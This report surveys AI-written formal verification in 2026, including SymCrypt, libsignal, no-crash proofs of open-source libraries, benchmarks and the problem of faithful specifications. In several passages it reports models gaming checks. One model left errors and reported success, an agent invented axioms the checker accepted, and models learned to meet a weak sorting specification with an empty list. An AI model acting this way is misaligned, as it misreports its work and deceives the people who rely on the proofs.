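The new proof has about half as many lines as the human one, but a shorter proof isn't always better. In a related experiment on the whole library, the agent left difficult arithmetic to the solver more than four times as often as the developers had. Such proofs are harder to read, and they can fail when the solver runs out of time, without showing which step went wrong. It isn't yet known how easily people or agents can repair them when the library changes.

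Ho and colleagues worked on a larger scale, verifying 16,680 lines of Rust, some of it already in SymCrypt and some experimental. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean functions. Rust's compiler restricts which parts of a program can change a piece of data, so Aeneas can leave memory addresses out of the translation. The proofs then deal mainly with what the code computes, which removes much of the work that made proofs about C so long.

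The agents began by writing a theorem for every Rust function, with placeholders for the proofs. People reviewed the main theorems before the agents started to prove them, because finding a missing precondition later could mean redoing a lot of work. At the start of the project, before AI agents were much help, one part of a single algorithm took about six months. By September 2026, agents could formalize, write and verify another algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review. The speedup wasn't all due to AI, because the tools had improved as well as the models.

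At three dollars a line, verifying all the Rust code would cost about $50,000. That rate is roughly a hundredth of seL4's $350 a line, but the comparison overstates the savings because the estimate appears to cover the use of the models and not the researchers' time, and because seL4 was unusually expensive. HACL*'s version of SHA-256 took about eight minutes of specialist work per line, or about $13 a line at $100 an hour.

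The proofs also uncovered bugs. One was in existing Rust code for FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers. A function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. It works in four steps:

1. Combine all the differences into one 16-bit number *d*, which is 0 only if the lists are equal.
2. Subtract 1 from *d* in 32-bit arithmetic. If *d* is 0, the result wraps around to 32 ones.
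3. Drop the lowest 16 bits.
4. Return the lowest eight of the bits that remain.

The code dropped eight bits instead of 16 in the third step. Equal lists still gave 255, so a test with equal lists would pass. But if *d* was 65,535, the function also returned 255 and treated different lists as equal. The theorem requires the right answer for every pair of lists, so no valid proof existed until somebody corrected the number of bits. SymCrypt's developers found another of the bugs independently by testing, and outside auditors found a third.

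AI models played a much smaller part in this work earlier in 2026. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reports that an AI prover completed the proofs of two theorems about a cryptographic library in February, but the researchers had to find the loop invariants themselves. By September, the agents in the SymCrypt project were routinely writing invariants.

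### Writing the code and the proof together

An agent that writes new code can choose a design that is easy to verify, and it can correct the program when a proof fails. Fang and Xiong's agent did both when it built an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, a family of processors. It put the calculations into functions that could be verified in Rocq, and left input and output to a small unverified layer. After proving properties of the functions, it used another tool to convert them into 2,848 lines of C++.

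Nobody intervened after supplying the requirements, so the agent also decided what to prove. For example, for an instruction that jumps to a computed address, it proved that the new address is correct, that the return address is stored in the right place, and that nothing else in memory changes. The interpreter passed 265 tests and did not crash in 12 hours of fuzzing. But an AI model also wrote the tests, so if it misread the RISC-V manual, the same mistake could be in the specification, the code and the tests.

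Philipp's project shows that this can happen. SPARK proved 49,280 verification conditions for his collection of programs, about 5,000 of them for the one program that a person had written. But most of the proofs show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside a buffer. Only a few components, including AES encryption, are proved to compute the right result. In a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent put two inputs to a key calculation in the wrong order. Every proof still succeeded because the order wasn't specified. The mistake was discovered when the program exchanged encrypted messages with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

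Philipp estimates that the agents reduced human effort by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate rests on a single comparison, in which a junior developer needed six weeks, or about 240 hours, for a FrodoKEM program similar to one that the agents completed with six hours of human supervision. The factor of 20 allows for the time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions.

The risk of a shared mistake is smaller if the specification comes from somewhere else. Ho and colleagues had an agent write code for ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures, and proved that it matches a formal version of the published standard. People can compare the formal version with the standard line by line, regardless of who wrote the program. The drawback of new code is that somebody has to adopt it. Verifying existing code avoids this, but the tools have to support the way its programmers wrote it. Aeneas,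 for example, doesn't support concurrent programs and supports only some of the code that Rust exempts from its safety rules.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers compare systems on fixed sets of tasks. Li and colleagues ran four recent models on three sets that concern software, first as ordinary coding agents and then with MAESTRO:

| Benchmark | Task | Ordinary agents | With MAESTRO |
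|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | Write 189 small programs and prove them correct | 189 | 189 |
| AlgoVeri | Do the same for 77 harder algorithms | 69–71 | 75–76 |
| NTP4VC | Prove 600 verification conditions from real projects | 574–589 | 586–589 proved, 11 shown to be false |

These benchmarks are close to saturation. With Claude Opus 5, MAESTRO settled all 600 conditions in NTP4VC. An earlier system built on GPT-5.4 had solved 176 tasks in Verina and 65 in AlgoVeri.

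One AlgoVeri task shows what a proof can add to tests. Two models wrote the textbook version of an algorithm for flows through a network, and it passed every test. But the proof failed because, when a connection was listed twice, the specification treated it differently from the textbook. An agent found a network on which the program gave the wrong answer, and one of the models then corrected the program and proved that it met the specification.

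All three benchmarks supply the specification, and their tasks are small compared with a real library. They don't test whether an agent can keep hundreds of proofs consistent or repair them after a change. Claude Fable 5 solved every Verina task as an ordinary agent, but without CryptoProver's controls it left errors in curve25519-dalek and reported success. So a high score on these benchmarks doesn't mean a model can verify a whole library unaided.

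### A prediction after one year

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that for most software, proofs cost more than the bugs they would prevent, but that AI would soon make them much cheaper. He expected models to write proofs without expert guidance within a few years. The main difficulty would then be specifying the right properties, and the main obstacle to adoption would be cultural.

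The results from 2026 support Kleppmann's view on cost. In another example, from the talk on the Lean website, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify the safety checker of Move, a language for programs on blockchains. It took him 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, although he still had to devise the new proof strategies himself. AI systems have also written proofs without expert guidance sooner than Kleppmann expected, at least for some small and medium-sized programs.

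He was also largely right that specifications take much less writing than proofs. The SymCrypt project has about 2,800 lines of formal standards and hardware descriptions, and 125,000 lines of proof. But the checker accepted 11 axioms that CryptoProver had invented, and the researchers found them only through an audit. His claim that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, because the checker will reject it, therefore needs a qualification.

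None of this shows that verification has become mainstream. Specialists ran these projects, and most of the projects were in cryptography, where published standards already define what the code must do. Cheaper proofs may not be enough to make verification mainstream. Kleppmann himself says that users bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers may have little incentive to spend even a modest amount on preventing them.

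## What have AI-written proofs established about widely used software?

CryptoProver and the agents in the SymCrypt project worked on source code, mostly for cryptographic algorithms defined in published standards. In autumn 2026, two projects instead proved theorems about the binaries of widely used software, so their results don't depend on a compiler being correct. Anthropic and Theorem had Claude prove that programs built from 123 open-source libraries don't crash. Google DeepMind used its Gemini models to prove that the library behind the Signal messaging app protects messages as intended.

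### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Few open-source libraries have a specification, but many have fuzz tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes widely used open-source projects around the clock, and each project supplies one or more fuzz targets for it. A fuzz target is a short function that receives a block of bytes and passes it to the library. One for the picture viewer might look like this in C:

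```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    show_picture(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

Nothing in this function describes the right picture. It only implies that the program should survive whatever bytes it receives. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications automatically, and Claude then proved that the programs meet them. Each theorem has roughly this form:

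*For every input shorter than 64 megabytes, if the modelled computer runs the compiled program on that input, the program exits normally.*

With this method, the team did not need to find out what each of 123 libraries is supposed to compute, because "don't crash" means much the same for all of them.

A proof about a binary needs a mathematical model of the processor. The model's state consists of the memory, the address of the next instruction and the registers (the few dozen numbers the processor can work on directly). The model defines how each instruction changes that state. In the original buffer check, for example, the compiled program adds *offset* and *len*, compares the sum with *size*, and jumps to an error routine if the sum is larger. RISC-V's addition instruction discards any overflow, so the model determines which of Hoare's three possibilities applies. The proof then fails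 at the instruction that reads a byte, because the address may lie outside the buffer.

Working with machine instructions also avoids the gap in CompCert's theorem, because an instruction that writes beyond the end of a buffer still has a defined effect.

A memory error can do harm without crashing the program. A processor raises an error only when a program touches memory that it has no right to use at all. If a long title in a picture viewer overwrites another of the viewer's own variables, the program may carry on. The specification therefore has to define which reads and writes count as errors. EconoTimes lists memory errors separately from crashes, so the theorems evidently cover more than the errors a processor would raise, but how much more depends on that definition.

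### The computer in the model

Programs also rely on the operating system, for instance to open a file or get more memory. The team therefore needed a model of how Linux can respond to each request. If Linux responds in a way that the model leaves out, the theorem doesn't cover what happens next.

RBC-Ukraine reports two further restrictions: the programs are statically linked and single-threaded. A statically linked program carries all the library code it needs in one file, so the theorem covers that code too. Most desktop programs instead load shared libraries from the system when they start, so the code that runs can differ between machines.

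A single-threaded program runs one sequence of instructions. A multithreaded program runs several at once, and their steps can interleave in different orders. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders, and two threads of 20 steps each have about 138 billion. Some memory errors occur only in a few of these orders. Browsers and most servers are multithreaded, so a proof about a single-threaded test program can't rule out such errors in browsers or those servers.

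The 64-megabyte limit is well above the size of most XML documents, but video files often exceed it. The limit matters in practice because a bug found in the image decoder during the project needed about that much input to appear. The theorem does not rule out a similar bug that needs 100 megabytes.

### What Claude found along the way

Like the buffer check, a library with a bug has no valid no-crash proof, so the attempt to prove it tends to expose the bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. Several could matter to an attacker:

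- In a decompression routine, a counter could drop below zero and wrap around, which could lead to a write outside the permitted memory.
- Another program read outside its memory only if it performed certain operations on open files in a particular order.
- libexpat, a popular library for reading XML, had a buffer overflow that now has an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
- A logic flaw let a user get around a restriction on loading files.

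The last of these isn't a crash at all, so the work uncovered more than the theorems strictly required.

RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude repaired the bugs itself and then proved the repaired versions correct. The proofs therefore don't cover older copies of these libraries, which still contain the bugs.

In one case Claude proved much more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's copy of the zlib compression library conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. As with the cryptographic algorithms, a published definition already existed. Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, using Verus for verification.

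### Why the proofs are so long

The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, though other reports put the figure as high as a billion. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or some 33 lines per instruction. 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would total about 143 million lines, which is much closer to the lower figure.

In cJSON, a small library that reads a common data format, 391 lines of C reportedly needed about 630,000 lines of proof. That is roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4 and about seven for SymCrypt.

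The comparison isn't quite fair, because the original seL4 proof was about C code and the SymCrypt proof is about Rust, and neither covers registers or individual instructions. A statically linked binary also contains parts of the standard library that the 391 lines don't include. The proofs probably also differ in style. The SymCrypt researchers deliberately kept theirs manageable. Ho and colleagues report that proofs under 100 lines make up more than half of their total proof volume, and that only 14 proofs exceed 500 lines.

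A proof's length matters mainly because checking takes computer time, if only a machine has to check it. Length becomes a bigger problem when the program changes. Recompiling a library with different settings can alter thousands of instructions even if the source code hasn't changed, and a theorem about the old binary doesn't apply to the new one. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of earlier proofs to lower the cost.

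### What a no-crash proof leaves open

The 239 entry points average about two per library. A fuzz target calls specific functions in a specific order with specific settings. If an application uses other settings, or calls functions that no target reaches, the theorem doesn't apply to those calls. Claude therefore hasn't proved that libexpat can't crash, even in single-threaded programs with small inputs.

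A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers, and such logic bugs seem to be common. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's study of 21 known logic bugs also found 316 others in older versions of the same four projects. The developers had already fixed or knew about 189, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. These counts are approximate because a language model confirmed the bugs and removed duplicates. In the same study, Claude found a serious flaw in Caliptra, a security component built into chips, that could let the chip run unapproved firmware without any crash.

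A third gap concerns the processor. RISC-V's small, clean instruction set is comparatively easy to model, but most laptops and servers have x86 processors and most phones have Arm ones. Compiling the same source code for another processor can change how it behaves. In C, for example, a plain character variable normally ranges from 0 to 255 on RISC-V Linux but from −128 to 127 on x86 Linux. Suppose a library uses each character of its input as an index into a 256-entry table. Every lookup stays inside the table on RISC-V, but on x86 the character with code 200 becomes −56, and the library reads memory in front of the table. A valid proof about the RISC-V binary would not rule out this bug in the x86 binary.

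Most memory errors don't depend on the processor in this way, so the project's repairs should help users on any machine, but the theorems don't carry over to other processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes an attempt to extend such proofs to x86. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 used AI models with expert guidance to prove a theorem about a complete 64-bit x86 program running on Linux. The theorem covers glibc, the standard library of most Linux systems. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. He concedes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. So far the result covers one binary, whereas Anthropic and Theorem's covered 239 entry points.

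### What Signal promises its users

Signal's security depends on keys that change constantly. Two people who have never been in touch must first establish a shared secret, even if one of them is offline. Signal's method for this is called PQXDH. Each user leaves public keys on a server in advance, and anyone who wants to write to that user combines them with keys of their own.

After that, the two phones derive a new key for every message. In simplified form, each phone holds a current key *k*ₙ and computes the next one with a function *H* that is easy to calculate and infeasible to reverse:

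*k*ₙ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ₙ)

A phone deletes each key after computing the next one. An attacker who steals *k*₅₀ can compute *k*₅₁ and every later key, but not *k*₄₉, so the earlier messages stay secret. To protect later messages too, the phones regularly agree on a fresh secret *s* and mix it in, so that the next key is *H*(*k*ₙ, *s*). An attacker who has *k*ₙ but has lost access to the phone doesn't know *s* and can't compute the next key. This combination is called a ratchet because an attacker can't run it backwards. Signal's current version, the Triple Ratchet, also mixes in secrets from a method meant to withstand quantum computers.

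These promises have conditions. If malware stays on the phone, it can read *s* along with everything else, and the ratchet doesn't help. Libnanews' *Signal* also points out that, under the published specification of PQXDH, recorded messages should stay secret after quantum computers arrive, but the mechanism that shows each person who the other is still relies on older mathematics. Someone with a quantum computer might therefore be able to impersonate a user in a new conversation.

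Sun and colleagues cite an estimate that Signal has been downloaded 218 million times. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol, so a flaw in it would affect a great many people.

### What DeepMind's agents proved

Google DeepMind announced its proof on 10 November 2026, along with AlphaProof Code, the system of AI agents that wrote it. The theorems cover PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet in libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol, which the team had compiled for 64-bit Arm processors (AArch64). According to Libnanews, the properties are confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain kinds of compromise.

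According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the team first settled the scope and wrote instructions for different kinds of agent to draft specifications, prove theorems and coordinate the other agents. Agents then wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its registers and memory, and the way Linux runs a program. The specifications of Signal's cryptography came next, with 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol itself. The largest part, 5.3 million lines, links the protocol to the individual instructions of the binary.

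About four fifths of the proof deals with the step from design to binary. In ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the project's researchers, Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri, defend that effort by saying that real vulnerabilities often lie in the gap between a design and its implementation. They also say that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol of this kind before, with or without AI. Verified code from HACL* and EverCrypt was already in millions of browsers, but that code computes single algorithms. A protocol's guarantees must hold across a whole exchange of messages, which an attacker may delay, drop or replay.

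The link between design and binary also deserves the closest scrutiny. Refinement alone doesn't preserve secrecy, so a binary could follow Signal's design in every exchange and still reveal a key through some choice the design leaves open. The value of the 1.2 million lines about the protocol therefore depends on exactly what the other 5.3 million prove.

### What the Signal proof takes on trust

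Libnanews reports that about 26,000 lines, containing the specifications and the description of the machine, have to be trusted without proof. These lines are 0.4% of the total, but nine times the length of the formal standards and hardware descriptions in the SymCrypt project.

Human experts helped write the specifications and reviewed all of them. After the proofs were finished, agents audited them and marked about 1% of the codebase for a person to recheck. If "codebase" means all 6.5 million lines, that is about 65,000 lines, more than the 26,000 that must be trusted. Agents also wrote the first version of the processor model. Every theorem about the binary relies on this model, so an error in it would be as damaging as an error in the specifications.

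The proof also assumes two things about the basic cryptographic algorithms. The first is that nobody can solve certain mathematical problems, such as recovering a private key from a public one, in a practical amount of time. Nobody has proved this for any public-key method in use, so every proof about such a protocol has to assume it or something like it. The second is that the code for these algorithms computes what it should. DeepMind's agents relied on a contract for each component without proving that the component fulfils it.

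Other people can remove that second assumption. Signal gets its elliptic-curve arithmetic from curve25519-dalek, for which both its developers and CryptoProver have proofs. But these proofs can't be combined directly with DeepMind's theorem. CryptoProver's proof is in Verus and is about Rust source code, while DeepMind's is in Lean and is about machine instructions. Somebody would have to show that the two describe the same component in the same way.

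### Two old bugs and four weeks

To test the system, the researchers put two old bugs back into a separate copy of Signal's code. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the changed version was insecure. This is much better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which could also mean that the prover wasn't good enough.

It also gives some reassurance about the specifications, since a specification too weak to exclude these bugs would have let both versions pass. But there were only two bugs, and Signal had fixed both long before, so the people who wrote the specifications may have known what to guard against.

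The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified. Anthropic's project found hundreds, but it covered 123 libraries of very uneven quality, while cryptographers had already examined Signal's code for years. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, relaying an Ars Technica report, adds that the Signal Foundation had verified parts of the code before and that this helped DeepMind's team work faster.

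DeepMind's whole effort took four weeks of calendar time, for an unstated number of researchers and agents. That isn't directly comparable with seL4, which took about twenty *person*-years, not the twenty years that Tom's Hardware gives. UA.News reports that DeepMind did the work free of charge and hasn't disclosed what it cost. The proof was therefore finished much sooner than one written by hand, but how much cheaper it was is unknown. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a few dollars per line of Rust can't be used to work this out, because their proofs cover only the source code.

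### How far this covers the app

The proof doesn't support the conclusion by Tom's Hardware that "Signal is safe", because the theorems don't cover the parts of the app outside its protocol library, libsignal. Those parts store old messages, show notifications, open pictures and check who is holding the phone. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the code that displays pictures could read messages after libsignal has correctly decrypted them.

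Even for libsignal, the verified binary isn't the one on most phones. The team compiled the library for Linux with a small amount of code around it. iPhones have the right type of processor but don't run Linux, and Android's build of the app is a different binary. The same caution applies to WhatsApp. The theorems about the protocol's design are relevant to any app that follows it faithfully, but those about the binary apply only to apps that run the same code, compiled the same way.

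Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, is more cautious in ETV Bharat's report, saying that earlier verification covered smaller parts of the code and that the new work gives Signal greater confidence in its privacy guarantees.

### Signal Shot

Signal Shot is a separate project with a wider goal. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes it as a Beneficial AI Foundation programme to fund a machine-checked proof of "the Signal messaging stack" in Lean. Runtime Verification plans to take part, so it has a stake in the project's success.

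Like the SymCrypt project, Signal Shot uses Aeneas and Lean to prove theorems about Rust source code. The work is organized in public. Tegmark's slides on the foundation's part in it show a map of which functions in curve25519-dalek call which others, with each function's verification status, and a public list of open tasks for contributors. Lean's developers have built new automation for projects with thousands of verification conditions, because a proof about something as large as Signal would be slow and painful with the older tools.

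The two Signal projects have opposite weaknesses. A theorem about source code still holds if the compiler settings change and can apply to the Android, iPhone and desktop versions, but users must trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler. A theorem about a binary doesn't require trust in either, but it holds only for that binary. The projects could also support each other, because Signal Shot's work on curve25519-dalek concerns the kind of component that DeepMind's proof assumes to be correct. Both projects use Lean, which makes their results easier to combine than if one of them had used Verus.

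### The two completed projects compared

| | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check | Confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises |
| Code covered | 239 entry points in 123 libraries, as RISC-V binaries | Key agreement and ratchet in libsignal, as an AArch64 binary |
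| Main assumptions | Models of RISC-V and Linux; one thread; static linking; inputs under 64 megabytes | Models of AArch64 and Linux; correct and unbroken cryptographic algorithms |
| Proof | About 180 million lines of Rocq | About 6.5 million lines of Lean |
| Human work | Library developers had already written the fuzz tests | Experts helped write and reviewed all specifications, and re-examined about 1% of the codebase |
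| New bugs found | Hundreds | None |
| Cost disclosed | Press reports give no figure | No |

Anthropic and Theorem proved a weak property of a lot of software, while DeepMind proved strong properties of a small amount. DeepMind's proofs needed more human work because strong properties are harder to state. Claude could derive 239 specifications from existing tests because "exits normally" needs almost no explanation. Experts have to state a property such as "keeps messages secret after a temporary compromise", and the part they have to get right runs to thousands of lines.

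### Has anyone else checked the proofs?

RBC-Ukraine calls Rocq, which checked Claude's proofs, a separate and independent tool. Rocq is independent of Claude, which is what matters for catching a faulty argument. But the project's own researchers ran it, on theorems they had chosen. An outside check would require someone else to obtain the binaries, specifications and proofs, run a proof checker on their own machine, and read the theorem statements.

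DeepMind is publishing its specifications and proof for Signal, so outsiders can check the proof themselves. It shouldn't be too long to check, since it is less than half the length of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean non-profit checked within a day. The Rocq proofs total 180 million lines and would take more work to check, but they are separate proofs, so many machines could check them at once. Reports on the two projects mention no such check by outsiders.

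Working out what DeepMind proved about Signal will take longer than running the checker. A reviewer has to understand both the protocol and the Arm instruction set, then read 26,000 lines of definitions, any of which could make the theorem weaker than its name suggests.

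## How can anyone tell whether the specification is right?

Anyone who wants to rely on the Signal proof has to judge whether 26,000 lines of definitions describe what Signal's users expect. A proof checker can't help, because it works only with the program, the specification and the proof. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) separates this question from whether the program meets its specification. Fedorin doubts that a better programming language can settle it, because the answer usually depends on how the software interacts with the outside world.

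### The sorting function that returns nothing

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate the problem with a function that should sort a list. Suppose its specification has one condition:

*For all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].*

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The proof is valid and very easy, which is why Tan's models learned the same trick during training.

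The obvious repairs don't go far enough. If the output must also be as long as the input, a program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 0, 0, 0. If the output must also contain the same values as the input and no others, the program can still return 1, 1, 3. The specification has to say that the output is a permutation of the input:

*For every value v, the output contains v exactly as many times as the input does.*

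For a list of numbers, the two conditions together allow only one answer. But if the function sorts invoices by date, two invoices from the same day can come out in either order. Somebody who knows what the invoices are for has to decide whether that matters.

### How specifications fail

The first sorting specification is too weak because it accepts programs that nobody wants. Specifications that only forbid things often have this fault, since a program that does nothing can satisfy them. The HACMS engineers avoided it by also proving that every valid message eventually reaches the quadcopter's motor controller. AI models may find such "eventually" properties harder to write. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) describes a failed attempt in March to get one from Claude, which kept producing more obvious conditions instead. The author warned that this might soon be out of date.

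A vacuous specification has assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A program's precondition can have the same fault, for instance if it requires a length to be both below 32 and above 64.

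Other specifications describe the wrong behaviour. In one of Amster and colleagues' examples, a function should remove the first element of an array, but its specification describes removing the last. A correct program would fail verification, which would alert somebody to the problem, but a program that also removed the last element would pass.

A specification can also be true of a model of the code but not of the code itself. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a system that uses a method called Raft to keep copies of data consistent across several machines. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

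The last kind of failure is an incomplete description of the attacker. Suppose a payroll system reports the average salary of any group an employee names, and its specification requires it to refuse groups of fewer than five. An attacker asks about five colleagues and learns that their average is $50,000. He then adds Alice to the group, and the average rises to $55,000. The totals are $250,000 and $330,000, so Alice earns $80,000. Both answers met the specification, because it didn't account for an attacker who combines answers.

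To prevent this, the specification has to cover whole sequences of requests and everything an attacker could calculate from the answers. Somebody has to decide how much the system may reveal, for example by allowing averages only for fixed departments, because a rule that no answer may depend on Alice's salary would forbid every average that includes her. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* points out that people rarely write down the assumptions that connect one component to another. It recommends naming everyone the system trusts and every property it must preserve. Doing so would force the payroll system's designers to ask why they trust an employee to make only one request.

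### Where specifications come from

Published standards are a good source of specifications because many people have already read and implemented them. But a standard can contain a flaw, as a draft of TLS 1.3 did. A standard for an encryption algorithm mainly defines the correct output, so the HACL* researchers had to add their own condition to prevent timing leaks.

**Existing tests** record some of what developers wanted the software to do, but they cover only the functions and settings that the tests run. The fuzz tests behind the no-crash theorems have the same limit.

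In *AI for Program Verification*, Cadar and Roychoudhury (2025) call generic properties such as memory safety "implicit specifications". These specifications don't cover requirements specific to the program, such as who may see an invoice.

**An older program** can serve as the specification for a new one that should behave identically. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes translating all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq to Lean. For each statement, a tool automatically generated the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. An AI model wrote the Lean version, another tool converted it back into Rocq, and the model proved that the result was equivalent to the original.

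Defining "equivalent" was the difficult part. Equality is too strict, because Rocq treats two separately defined data types as different even if their definitions are identical. The usual alternative is isomorphism, which requires a way to convert each version into the other and back without losing anything. But by that standard all true statements are equivalent, so "1 = 1" would be an acceptable translation of "my compiler is correct". Theorem therefore also required the parts of the two statements to correspond.

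Models completed 97% of the translations without help. Six difficult statements blocked the rest, and people spent about 15 hours solving them. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years. Because one definition of equivalence covered all 1,276 statements, nobody had to write a specification for each. However, the book is far tidier than most software. The method also preserves old mistakes, so a perfect translation of the original buffer check would still let the attacker in.

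Language models could infer specifications for software that has none. Cadar and Roychoudhury propose that AI agents work out the preconditions and postconditions of every function from the code, its documentation, developers' discussions and published protocol descriptions. The risk is that the inferred specification describes what the code does instead of what it should do.

Judging specifications by how often they verify favours those that repeat the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task was to count the cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and grows by a border of neighbouring cells at each step. A correct program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied that formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it was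 also given the task, it defined the count step by step, as the task did. Proving that the program met this specification would have checked the formula, but the proof needed an induction that the tool couldn't do automatically.

### Testing a specification

**Planting bugs** is one of the most direct tests. Engineers put a known mistake into the program and see whether the proof still succeeds. If it succeeds for a sorting function that returns an empty list, the specification is too weak. DeepMind did this with two old Signal bugs. The test covers only the kinds of mistakes engineers think to plant.

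**Proving expected consequences** doesn't require a program. A correct sorting specification should imply that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. For the payroll system, engineers could try to prove that no sequence of requests reveals one person's salary, and the attempt would expose the trick with Alice. They can also try to derive a contradiction from the preconditions, which would show that the specification is vacuous.

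**Running the specification on examples** means turning the postcondition into a program that accepts or rejects answers. For a sorting task, the program should accept 1, 3, 3 as the sorted form of 3, 1, 3 and reject 1, 1, 3 and the empty list. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) applied a check of this kind to 1,316 AI-written programs that had already passed formal verification and ordinary tests. Of these, 535 (41%) also passed the checks on their preconditions and postconditions. The proofs for the rest guaranteed less than the task required, or something different.

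A similar method can test a model against the code. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This doesn't prove that the model and the code agree, but it would probably have revealed that the Raft model didn't describe Etcd.

**Translating the specification back into English** makes it easier to compare with the original request. Amster and colleagues found that an AI model given both the request and the specification tends to read the request's meaning into the specification. Their tool therefore has one model describe the specification without access to the request, and a second model compare that description with the request. They tested the tool on both intact and deliberately damaged specifications in four formal languages. All 182 damaged examples in Dafny still passed verification.

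The score averages the share of faithful specifications a method accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. A single model that saw both texts scored 80% to 84%, depending on the language, and the two-step method scored 88% to 93%. Part of the gain came from better instructions, and most of the rest from fewer false alarms. With the strongest model as judge, a variant of the two-step method had almost no advantage over a single model with the same instructions.

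**Independent authorship** helps only if the authors make different mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula. Let *b* be the chance that an author makes a certain mistake on a given task, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses it. If E stands for the average over all tasks, then:

*P(the mistake survives) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)*

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the author and the reviewer tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose neither ever fails on the easy half of the tasks, and each fails 20% of the time on the hard half. Each fails 10% of the time overall, so multiplying the two rates gives a 1% chance that a mistake gets past both of them on a given task. The true chance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%.

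People show this effect too. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem cites two 2026 studies that found a similar pattern among AI coding agents. Using models from two companies may not help much, because both may have learned from the same public code. He would have people make the final decision on specifications, since code that matches a mistaken specification will pass every later check against it.

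**Expert review** has limits as well. SciTechDaily reports on a study in which people judged formal specifications written as formulas, in near-ordinary language or as decision trees. They were right about 45% of the time in every format. People with training in formal specifications did only slightly better than novices, but were much more confident. That is a good reason to give reviewers examples and planted bugs to work with, not just a specification to read.

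### How often AI-written specifications are faithful

Many studies measure only whether code passes verification against its specification, not whether the specification is right. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), for instance, reports that 31.4% of 2,727 functions with specifications from older AI models passed verification.

Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness directly. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 903 gave wrong answers. Three models received each task and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification. If the program is faulty, a faithful specification should make verification fail. These are the results for the 903 faulty programs:

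| Specification | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, so verification failed | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong, but verification still failed | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Copied the program's mistake, so verification succeeded | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Too weak, so verification succeeded | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclear | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Not valid in the specification language | 176 | 413 | 390 |

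Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. This probably understates what AI can do, because the researchers turned off the models' thinking mode. They also judged faithfulness automatically, by running test cases. In a sample of 50 of GPT-5.5's specifications, this method found seven faithful ones, while people found 15.

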